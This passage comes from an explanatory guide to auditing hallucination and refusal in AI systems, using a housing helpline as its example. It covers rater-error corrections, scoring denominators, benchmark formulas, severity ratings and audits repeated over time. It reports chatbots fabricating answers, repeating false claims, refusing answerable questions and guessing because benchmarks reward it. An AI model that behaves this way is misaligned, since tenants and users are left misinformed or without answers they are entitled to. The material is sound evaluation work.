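Human labels are expensive, so an operator may want to measure the rater's errors once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of fabrications differs in the new set of claims, provided that the rater's chance of error depends only on whether a claim is fabricated. That condition can easily fail. For example, a new version of the helpline might paraphrase the handbook more freely, and the rater might then flag more of its sound claims.

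Suppose the new version fabricates 5% of its claims, down from 6.7%, but the rater's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The rater now flags 13.5% of claims, and correcting with the old specificity gives an estimated fabrication rate of 11.3%. The operator would wrongly conclude that the new version was much worse.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. The study measured a rater's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 for a useless rater and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when rating Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when rating Gemma 3's. Using one shared correction to compare the two models' accuracy put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. On mathematics questions, where the values were 0.52 and 0.40, the corrected estimates did relatively well. In simulations with a poor rater and a large difference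 in J, a shared correction gave estimates further from the truth than no correction.

Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems should not share a correction. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

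estimated rate = rate found by people in the sample + λ × (model's rate for all claims − model's rate for the sample)

Suppose people find that 6.7% of a random sample of the helpline's claims are fabricated. The model flags 10% of the same sample but 12% of all claims, which suggests that the sample had slightly too few fabrications. With λ set to 0.5, the estimate rises to 7.7%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so when the model is a poor rater, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate. This is why PPI++ performed better than the older correction in Fiedler's simulations when the rater was poor.

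PPI++ needs human labels for the system under audit, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the rest of the claims. For the helpline, PPI++ seems the better choice if the auditors can label a random sample of each version's claims. If they have to add extra fabrications to the sample, the older correction is safer, as long as the rater makes errors at the same rates on the added fabrications as on ordinary ones.

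Whichever method they use, auditors should publish both the observed and corrected rates, along with the human label counts, the prompt and the exact version of the rating model. Cochran recorded only the model's general name for the first run of his claim-level analysis. When he later repeated requests with unchanged inputs, 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed, and the overall rates moved by up to four percentage points.

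## Combining fabrication and refusal into a risk rating

An operator can't judge whether a helpline is good enough from its corrected fabrication rate alone, because a helpline can lower that rate by declining more questions. To give a rating, the auditors have to decide how many lost answers they would accept to avoid one fabrication. Published scores differ widely on this tradeoff, and readers sometimes have to infer it from a score's denominator.

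### Three denominators

Suppose the operator tests two systems on the same 100 questions, whose answers are all in the handbook. System A gets 70 right, fabricates 20 answers and refuses 10 questions. System B gets 45 right, fabricates 5 and refuses 50.

| Fabrications as a share of | A | B | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20/100 = 20% | 5/100 = 5% | The risk to a tenant who asks a question |
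| Attempted answers | 20/90 = 22% | 5/50 = 10% | The risk to a tenant who has received an answer |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20/30 = 67% | 5/55 = 9% | How often the system fabricates when it doesn't give the right answer |

A's rate is four times, about twice or about seven times B's, depending on the denominator. Someone selling B would have reason to quote the last comparison because it favours B most.

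A system can improve two of these rates without becoming more reliable. If A refused half of its attempted answers at random, it would have about 35 right, 10 fabricated and 55 refused. Its fabrication rate per question would fall from 20% to 10%, and its rate per question not answered correctly would fall from 67% to 15%. The rate per attempted answer would stay at 22%, because random refusals remove right and wrong answers in proportion. That rate is therefore the hardest of the three to lower by refusing, but it does not show that about half the tenants now get no answer.

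### Putting a price on a fabrication

The simplest combined score is right answers minus fabrications, which gives A 50 and B 40. Under this score, one right answer offsets one fabrication. If the penalty is *L* points per fabrication instead, A scores 70 − 20*L* and B scores 45 − 5*L*. The scores are equal when 15*L* = 25, so B scores higher when *L* is above about 1.67.

That figure is simple to interpret if A and B perform identically on the 50 questions that B attempts. A then attempts 40 more and gets 25 right and 15 wrong, a success rate of 62.5%. Whether A is better depends on whether tenants should receive answers to those 40 questions that are right 62.5% of the time.

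The general rule follows from comparing the two choices for a single question. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, and refusing earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 1.67 | 62.5% | 37 | 37 |
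| 4 | 80% | −10 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | −110 | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | −310 | −50 |

An operator can also use the rule in reverse to derive the penalty from the reliability tenants need. If housing advisers think a tenant is better off with "I don't know" than with a deadline that is less than 95% likely to be right, the penalty for a wrong deadline is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. At that penalty, a helpline that refused every question would score 0 and beat both systems. This counterintuitive result is consistent with the advisers' judgement, because B's answers are right only 90% of the time.

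The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. If the scoring also deducts *r* points for a refusal, as his version allows, the threshold becomes (*L* − *r*) ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 4 and a deduction of half a point for refusing, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. The deduction can represent the burden on a tenant who has to wait for an adviser after a refusal.

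Most tests of language models have used the scoring in the first row of the table. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess can never lower the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such grading is never to abstain, and lists well-known benchmarks that use it, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist, since developers optimise models to do well on tests and guessing raises scores. They want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, and think adding more hallucination tests will not be enough.

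The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is sound, but it is less clear how much of a model's guessing comes from these incentives and how much from its inability to judge whether its answers are correct. A penalty can reduce only the guessing caused by incentives, unless training also improves the model's estimate of *p*.

These scores also treat every refusal alike, which is right only if the documents contain all the answers. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions have no answer in the handbook. A fabricated answers to 20 of them and declined the other 10. B fabricated answers to 5 and declined 25, and also refused 25 questions that the handbook answers. Each system's totals are unchanged. If an honest refusal now earns a point, as a right answer does, A scores 80 − 20*L* and B scores 70 − 5*L*. B now scores higher at any penalty above 0.67, including the ordinary penalty of 1. Auditors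 therefore have to separate honest refusals from over-refusals before they calculate a combined score.

### The AA-Omniscience scores

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models had no documents or search tools, so the test measures what they remember, not how well they follow a source. They were told to answer only if confident. A grading model then labelled each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

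If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with those four labels, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. A would score 50 and B 40, so A would rank higher. The hallucination rate, which uses the third denominator from the first table, would be 67% for A and 9% for B, so B would rank higher.

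This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. In the original results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the other 61% of questions, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They say this is rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

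In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. The September results below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the GPT-6.2 rates from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other results from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

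| Model and effort setting | Test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Original, September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Original, September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | Version 1.1 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | Version 1.1 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | Version 1.1 | About 57% (calculated) |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | Version 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Version 1.1 | 4% |

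The drop from 92% to 51% is a real improvement, because both models were tested on the same version and GPT-6 Astra also got more questions right. The apparent rise from 51% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may be due only to the new questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the index, now called the net score, at 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so its score implies that it is wrong on about 12% and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Despite its lead, it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The two Gemini models are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, since the rate's denominator can't be larger than the whole test. That would be a strong reason to prefer them for a helpline where wrong answers do serious harm, although a test of memory is weak evidence of how a model answers from a handbook.

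A model that knows little can also get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. Artificial Analysis at one point listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%. The Gemini models' low rates probably have a different cause, because Carbon at its high setting was the best model on the whole benchmark in late October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

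The denominator can also make the hallucination rate rise when a system improves. Suppose system A now correctly answers five of the ten questions it had refused, and nothing else changes. Its rate rises from 20/30 (67%) to 20/25 (80%).

This affects the Intelligence Index, the company's general ranking of models, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Of those 15 points, A would get 8.7 and B would get 9.0, whereas A ranks above B on the net score. After learning its five new answers, A would drop to 8.5. A system that refused everything would get 5 points, as many as one that got half the questions right and the other half wrong.

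### Refusals as a separate number in HalluLens

Bang and colleagues don't combine fabrication and refusal into one score. For one part of HalluLens, they generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and reported three rates: the share of questions a model refused, the share of its attempted answers that were wrong, and the share of all questions it got right. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

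| Model | Refused | Wrong, of attempted answers | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |

The 13 models tested are older, but they show how the choice of scoring method can change the ranking in any audit. GPT-4o gave the most right answers. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.66 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers per question and also the fewest right ones. An audit that published only fabrications per question would rank it safest, although nearly half of the answers it gave were wrong.

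The researchers call the refusals false because they assume that the models saw Wikipedia during training and should know the answers. But a model may have seen a page and kept nothing from it, and then "I don't know" is true. The label is easier to defend for a RAG system, because the auditors can check whether the handbook has the answer.

HalluLens also tests for the opposite fault by asking about animals, brands and other things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 405B described them as real in 6.9% of cases, compared with 24.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, although the two models refused similar shares of the Wikipedia questions (56.8% and 52.0%). The larger model was therefore better at choosing what to refuse, which can't be seen from refusal rates alone.

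### Other formulas in use

CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems that Meta released in 2024, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, half a point for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one, then averages the points. If all their right answers were perfect, A and B would score 0.5 and 0.4, in the same order as on AA-Omniscience. The half point raises the threshold for attempting answers that are unlikely to be perfect. A system that can give an acceptable answer at best should attempt it when *p*/2 exceeds 1 − *p*, which means its chance of success must be above 67%.

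Companies also write their own formulas. Curiosity's *Grounded Answer Evaluation*, a software vendor's guide for its customers, defines

hallucination risk = 1 − (faithfulness × citation correctness).

Faithfulness is the share of claims that the cited sources support. A citation is correct if the source exists, the user has permission to open it, and it supports the claim. The risk is 1 − faithfulness × the share of citations that are correct. This formula can count one fault twice, because an unsupported claim with a citation lowers both scores. If every claim has one citation, 3% of claims are unsupported, and all the other citations are correct, the risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.9%.

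That would fail Curiosity's limit of 5%, which the guide describes as roughly the point where users start to lose trust. The guide gives no evidence for this figure, so an operator should treat it as a default setting rather than a finding.

The formula excludes refusals. The guide scores them separately, by averaging how often the system declines when it should and how often it answers when it should. A wrong answer still counts as answering. A system that never refuses gets 0 and 1, and one that always refuses gets 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so the average is much less informative than the two rates behind it.

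Artificial Analysis uses a stricter approach in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which AI agents produce legal documents for 120 tasks. A task earns credit only if the work meets every criterion, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. But incomplete work also scores zero, so inventing the missing part, such as a precedent, doesn't lower the score of an agent that would have failed the task anyway.

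### Severity and likelihood

All the formulas so far give equal weight to a wrong telephone extension and a wrong appeal deadline unless someone decides that one is material. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. AgenticFinBench's deductions for minor, major and critical errors apply the severity rating to single answers.

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues applied both ideas to medicine in a study of AI-written consultation notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, which the researchers had produced with 18 combinations of prompts and methods. The clinicians found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, and the rest as minor.

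The notes also wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A helpline audit that counted invented fees but ignored missing conditions could overlook most of the serious errors.

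The rate of 1.47% is a share of sentences, but the share of notes is more relevant because a doctor signs a whole note. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences. If each was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one, and up to 19% could have contained a major one.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on AI summaries, cites a review of 30 medical studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

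An average severity score gives little information about the worst cases. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, compared with 4.50 for doctors' notes. These means suggest that the AI notes were less safe, but they don't show whether a few were dangerous or many were slightly worse. The study also gives the number of ratings at each point on the scale, which is more useful. For example, completeness averaged 4.00 for the AI notes, but 12 of 150 ratings were 2. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, on stroke care, rates harmfulness on a three-point scale, separately from the frequency of hallucinations and omissions.

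For the helpline, the auditors could use a matrix like this:

| Share of answers affected | Minor: wastes a few minutes | Serious: costs money | Grave: loses a legal right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | Medium | High |
| Above 1 in 100 | Medium | High | High |

A wrong telephone extension is minor, an invented £100 fee is serious, and a deadline that is two days too late is grave. The auditors place each kind of error in its cell, and the helpline's overall rating comes from the worst cell that applies. If 100 answers contain three wrong extensions and one wrong deadline, the deadline puts the helpline in the high-risk group.

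An average would hide the grave error. If a minor error scores 1 point and a grave one scores 10, the three minor errors and one grave error total 13 points, or 0.13 per answer across 100 answers. Thirteen minor errors, such as wrong extensions, would give the same average.

The likelihood should reflect the mix of questions tenants ask rather than the mix in the audit. Suppose half the audit questions are about deadlines, but only a tenth of tenants' questions are. If the helpline fabricates 4% of its answers about deadlines and 1% of the others, the overall fabrication rate is 2.5% in the audit but 1.3% for tenants' questions.

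### Two ways to get a misleading rating

An auditor can test any rating scheme by applying it to two imaginary helplines. One refuses all 100 questions, although the handbook contains the answers to most of them. The other gives 99 perfect answers and one serious fabrication.

| Scheme | Refuses everything | One grave fabrication in 100 | Who chose the weights or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience net score | 0 | 98 | Artificial Analysis |
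| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 0%, the best possible | 100%, the worst possible | Artificial Analysis |
| HalluLens | 100% refused; error rate undefined | 1% of attempted answers wrong | No combined score |
| CRAG | 0 | 0.98 | The benchmark's designers |
| Curiosity's risk formula | Undefined | 2%, within the 5% limit | The vendor |
| Harvey LAB-AA rule | 0%, the worst possible | 99% | Artificial Analysis, with the legal software company Harvey |
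| Severity matrix | Low | High | The auditors |

The Curiosity figure assumes one claim and one citation per answer. The hallucination rate is 100% because the helpline fabricated its answer to the only question it didn't get right. On a small test, this rate becomes unstable when a system is doing well.

Only the matrix rates the second helpline high-risk for the right reason, but it rates the first low-risk. It seems better to publish two ratings, one for the risk from fabrications and one for usefulness, based on the share of answerable questions that the helpline answers correctly. The first helpline would then be correctly rated low-risk but useless. The auditors could instead add over-refusals to the matrix as another kind of error, since a tenant who isn't told a deadline may miss it. But this would blur an important difference between refusals and fabrications, because a tenant who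 is refused an answer at least knows that she has to ask elsewhere.

Every scheme depends on someone's judgement about weights or limits. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for a right answer, and the matrix's limit of 1 in 1,000 is also a choice. The operator should be able to explain its choices by how they affect people. If the helpline gives 10,000 answers a month, a limit of 1 in 1,000 means that ten tenants a month could receive a wrong deadline. A housing adviser can judge better than a software vendor whether that is tolerable, and should do so before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an operator that finds a rate of 1.1% will be tempted to move the limit.

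### How sure the rating is

If auditors find no fabrications in 100 answers, the true rate may still be about 3%. With a true rate of *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 100 answers, this chance falls to 5% when *f* is 2.95%, so a higher rate would rarely give this result. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to approximate this upper limit as 3 ÷ *n*.

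To place the helpline in the top row of the matrix, the auditors would need to show that grave fabrications affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, which takes about 3,000 answers without a single one. With 100 answers and one grave fabrication, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which covers parts of all three rows. The helpline could therefore be medium-risk or high-risk. A cautious auditor would give a provisional rating based on the upper end of the interval.

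Parts of the comparison between A and B are also uncertain. Per question, the intervals for their fabrication rates are 13% to 29% for A and 2% to 11% for B, so B clearly fabricates less often. Per attempted answer, the intervals are 15% to 32% for A and 4% to 21% for B, which overlap partly because B attempted only 50 answers. A's 10-point lead on right answers minus fabrications has a margin of error of about 20 points if the two sets of results are independent. Since both systems were asked the same questions, the auditors can usually get a narrower margin by comparing the results question by question.

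A small test can't reliably detect a small rise in risk. Curiosity recommends 60 to 100 questions and suggests blocking a software update if the risk rises by more than about two percentage points. With 100 independent answers and a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so chance alone would often produce a change that large.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found almost no variation in the index, which is good evidence that a single run is enough for their question set. But a different set of questions could give different scores. For Claude Fable 5.2, the margin of error from the choice of 3,000 questions is about 2.4 points on the net score.

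All these figures assume independent answers, and claims in one answer are not independent. If the 100 answers contain 400 claims and none is fabricated, the rule of three appears to give a limit of 0.75%. The effective number of claims is smaller:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number per answer, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 claims are equivalent to 160 independent ones and the limit is 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100 and the limit returns to 3%. Auditors who find no fabrications can't estimate ρ from their results, so they should count answers instead of claims.

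Answers can also be related. If the 100 questions are 25 questions in four versions each, a missing handbook page may spoil all four answers on its topic. In the worst case, the auditors have only 25 independent results, and finding no fabrications is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The intervals also don't account for raters' labelling errors, which add uncertainty.

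## How long an audit of a changing system stays true

Suppose the auditors collected the helpline's answers in the first week of June 2026 and found a fabrication in 5% of them. By December the operator has switched to a newer language model and published a new edition of the handbook. The 5% figure is still correct for that week in June, but it may not describe the helpline that tenants use in December.

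A point-in-time audit, whose answers all date from a short period, can support a statement such as "From 1 to 5 June 2026, version 3 of the helpline, using the May edition of the handbook, fabricated something in 5% of its answers to these questions." An operator who shortens this to "the helpline fabricates 5% of its answers" is making a forecast, which needs separate evidence about how much the helpline, its documents and its users change.

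### Five sources of change

| What changes | Label it disturbs | Helpline example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, from one run to the next | Any label | The same question gets "28 days" on one try and "30 days" on the next |
| The model or its instructions | Mainly honest refusal and fabricated | A new model guesses a fee that the old one declined to give |
| The index or search engine | Mainly unsupported, misgrounded and over-refusal | The search stops returning the page on appeals |
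| The world | Grounded | Parliament cuts the time for appeals to 21 days |
| The mix of questions | No single label, but the overall rate | More tenants ask about deadlines |

Chance plays a part because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Getting a question right every time is much harder than getting it right on average. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

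A small edit to the instructions can matter as much as switching to a new model. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that giving them examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate, with more material that gov.uk did not support. An operator who adds sample answers to the prompt to shorten the helpline's answers could therefore get more unsupported claims.

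A rebuilt index can do more damage than a new model, though operators may see it as routine maintenance. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sorted 1,497 wrong answers by six chatbots to questions about the day's news. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a different source on the same topic. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but one model found an English-language page giving 10–12% and answered 10%. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer. Language models did the sorting, so the exact shares are less certain than the pattern.

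When a fact changes in the world, the label on a claim about it changes only once the source is updated. The helpline's "28 days" stays grounded, though outdated, until the handbook gives the new 21-day limit. Suppose the operator publishes a corrected handbook on Tuesday but forgets to rebuild the index. The helpline gives the same answer as on Monday, but the claim is now contradicted. The label on a refusal can change in the same way. "The handbook gives no appeal fee" is an honest refusal until the operator adds a page on fees, when it becomes an over-refusal with a false reason.

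Public chatbots make this mistake too. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) records that in late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told European journalists that he was still pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

A changed mix of questions alters the overall rate even if the helpline answers every question as before. In the previous section's example, where the helpline fabricated more often about deadlines than about other topics, the overall rate would rise from 1.3% to 2.2% if a new law raised the share of tenants' questions about deadlines from 10% to 40%. The wording of questions can have a larger effect. In the Stanford news audit, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70% when each question contained one false detail. If tenants repeated a false rumour about a 14-day deadline in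 their questions, the accuracy of a helpline that had passed its audit could fall in the same way.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run one of the few audits designed to catch changes from day to day. In 2026 its fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team wrote a benchmark answer for each question and published the questions and answers with the report.

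They scored the chatbots on five criteria:

- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence;
- transparency, which covers citing good sources and admitting uncertainty;
- timeliness, or whether the information is current and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be stale;
- consistency, or whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question;
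- civic responsibility, which covers balance on questions that matter to democracy.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave old figures or policies as current. Several also stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, another example of the missing-qualifier fault. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

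If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, an audit on either day alone gives a misleading picture. But most of the faults Full Fact describes recurred, so a careful one-day audit would probably have found many of them. Daily repetition seems to have been most useful for measuring consistency. It adds little to the range of subjects covered, because 70 answers to one question about voter ID give no information about a chatbot's answers on tenancy law.

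If auditors ask a question only once a day and the answer changes overnight, they cannot tell whether the change is due to chance or to an update that the developer did not announce. They can separate the two by asking the question ten times each day. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, chance is enough to explain the change.

### Refusals and false claims over time

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began publishing regular audits of chatbots in 2024. According to Euronews (2025), it gives the chatbots three prompts for each of ten false claims. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written to get round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard then records whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no response.

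NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table's debunk rates for those two months are calculated from its other columns. The June figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
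| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots that had declined nearly a third of prompts answered all of them a year later. "Nearly doubles" is accurate for false answers but leaves out the 14-point rise in correct ones. Among prompts that got a response, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, the newer chatbots score higher only if the penalty for a false answer is less than about 0.82 times the credit for a correct one.

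The choice of headline measure can reverse the result. In its monthly reports, NewsGuard counts both false claims and non-responses as failures, and by that measure the fail rate dropped from 49% to 35%. In its press release on the same data, NewsGuard (2025) said the average fail rate had doubled, which is true only if non-responses aren't counted as failures.

NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots gained web search, stopped declining prompts, and began to rely on unreliable sites. This is plausible, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers made two changes in the same period. They gave the chatbots web access and updated them to respond to more prompts instead of declining. An audit of the finished products can't show how much each change contributed.

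The monthly figures also make the trend in false claims look weaker than the anniversary comparison suggests. Non-responses fell at every step in the table, but false claims rose, fell and rose again. If NewsGuard had made its comparison in July 2025, the increase would have been from 18% to 20%. Each audit uses only ten current falsehoods, so one that every chatbot repeats can add ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. By January 2026 the audits were quarterly, and the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

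The BBC's repeated audit points the other way. Its journalists rated 362 answers about the news in December 2024 and 237 in May and June 2025, the second time as part of a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Refusals fell from 13 to 1. The share of answers with any significant issue also fell, from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini, which gave 12 of the 13 earlier refusals, also improved most on accuracy, with its share of answers with a significant accuracy issue falling from 46% to 25%.

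If the answers are independent, the 14-point fall in issues of any kind is too large to be due to chance. The change in accuracy might be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a rise of about one point to a fall of 13. The comparison has other weaknesses, which the EBU partly acknowledges. The second round used new core questions and tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, whereas the BBC's first round tested paid ones. If paid versions are better, these figures understate how much the assistants improved.

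The two series probably differ because their questions differ. A chatbot that declines one of NewsGuard's prompts can't repeat the false claim in it, so fewer refusals mean more chances to repeat one. Most of the BBC's questions were ordinary ones with answers in the news, so better search could turn a refusal into a correct reply. A helpline gets both kinds of question, so when a new version refuses less often, the auditors should take the questions that only the old version declined and check whether the new one answers them from the handbook or invents something.

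The latest of these audits also shows that testing can change the system. In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false narratives to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR separately checked the AI summaries in search engines and sent Microsoft the queries on which its summaries had failed. Those queries no longer produce a summary, and Google said it had updated some of its responses too. This helps users, but repeating the test would now overstate how well the products handle questions nobody has reported.

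### Testing the wrong product

An audit can also be outdated or irrelevant because it tested a different product from the one people use. The first version of the Stanford legal study, published in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement that Price (2024) reproduced in *New Findings*. The company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law and would understandably do badly at it. It said the right tool was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which it had now made available to the researchers.

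The researchers tested the Westlaw tool within a week. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), updated on 30 May, reports that it hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other two tools.

Thomson Reuters was right that a hallucination rate applies to a particular product and use. A tenancy helpline that does badly on employment law questions may still answer tenancy questions well. The retest doesn't refute this, but it undermines the suggestion that the suitable product would hallucinate less. The dispute also shows why access matters, since outside auditors can only test what a vendor lets them use or buy.

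The company also asked researchers to set benchmarks and definitions with the industry. Vendors know what their products are for, so auditors should ask them before choosing questions. Letting a vendor help define a hallucination is riskier, given how narrowly LexisNexis had defined "hallucination-free". Full Fact, by contrast, argues that auditors must come from outside the companies they examine.

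### Whether snapshots are worth having

The results of a one-off audit of a live system can go out of date quickly, and a sceptic could conclude that such audits are worthless. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the Stanford researchers finished collecting answers. The rate of false claims NewsGuard measured rose from 20% to 35% in a month. Even rankings may not last. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the search assistant Perplexity debunked every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit and repeated almost half of them a year later.

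The sceptic is right to distrust undated ratings. A helpline that puts "low risk" on its home page, with no date or version, is asking tenants to rely on an untested forecast. But a dated result can still settle a dispute about the past. If a vendor promised in 2024 that its product never invents anything, one invented case from that year's product refutes the promise, whatever the product does now. Dated results also allow a fair comparison between systems that received the same questions in the same week, which an operator needs when choosing between two suppliers that month.

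Some faults also persist. Gemini had significant problems with sources in about 47% of its answers to the BBC in both December 2024 and May 2025, though Google had changed the model in between. For this fault, the December audit would still have been a reasonable guide in May.

How long an audit result stays accurate depends a good deal on who controls the system. Someone auditing a public chatbot may not know when the developer updates it. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the same 11 chatbots as the January edition and gives a version number only for ChatGPT, so readers can't tell whether the other ten had changed. A helpline's operator can often keep the model version, the instructions and the index unchanged, and decides when to publish a new handbook. An audit of that helpline should stay accurate for longer, although the law and the tenants' questions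 will still change.

### Designing an audit to repeat

The simplest addition is for the auditors to ask each question several times on the same day and report both the average fabrication rate and the share of questions with at least one fabrication. Extra runs add less information than extra questions. If the auditors ask 100 questions five times each and the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.8, the 500 answers give only as much information as about 119 independent ones.

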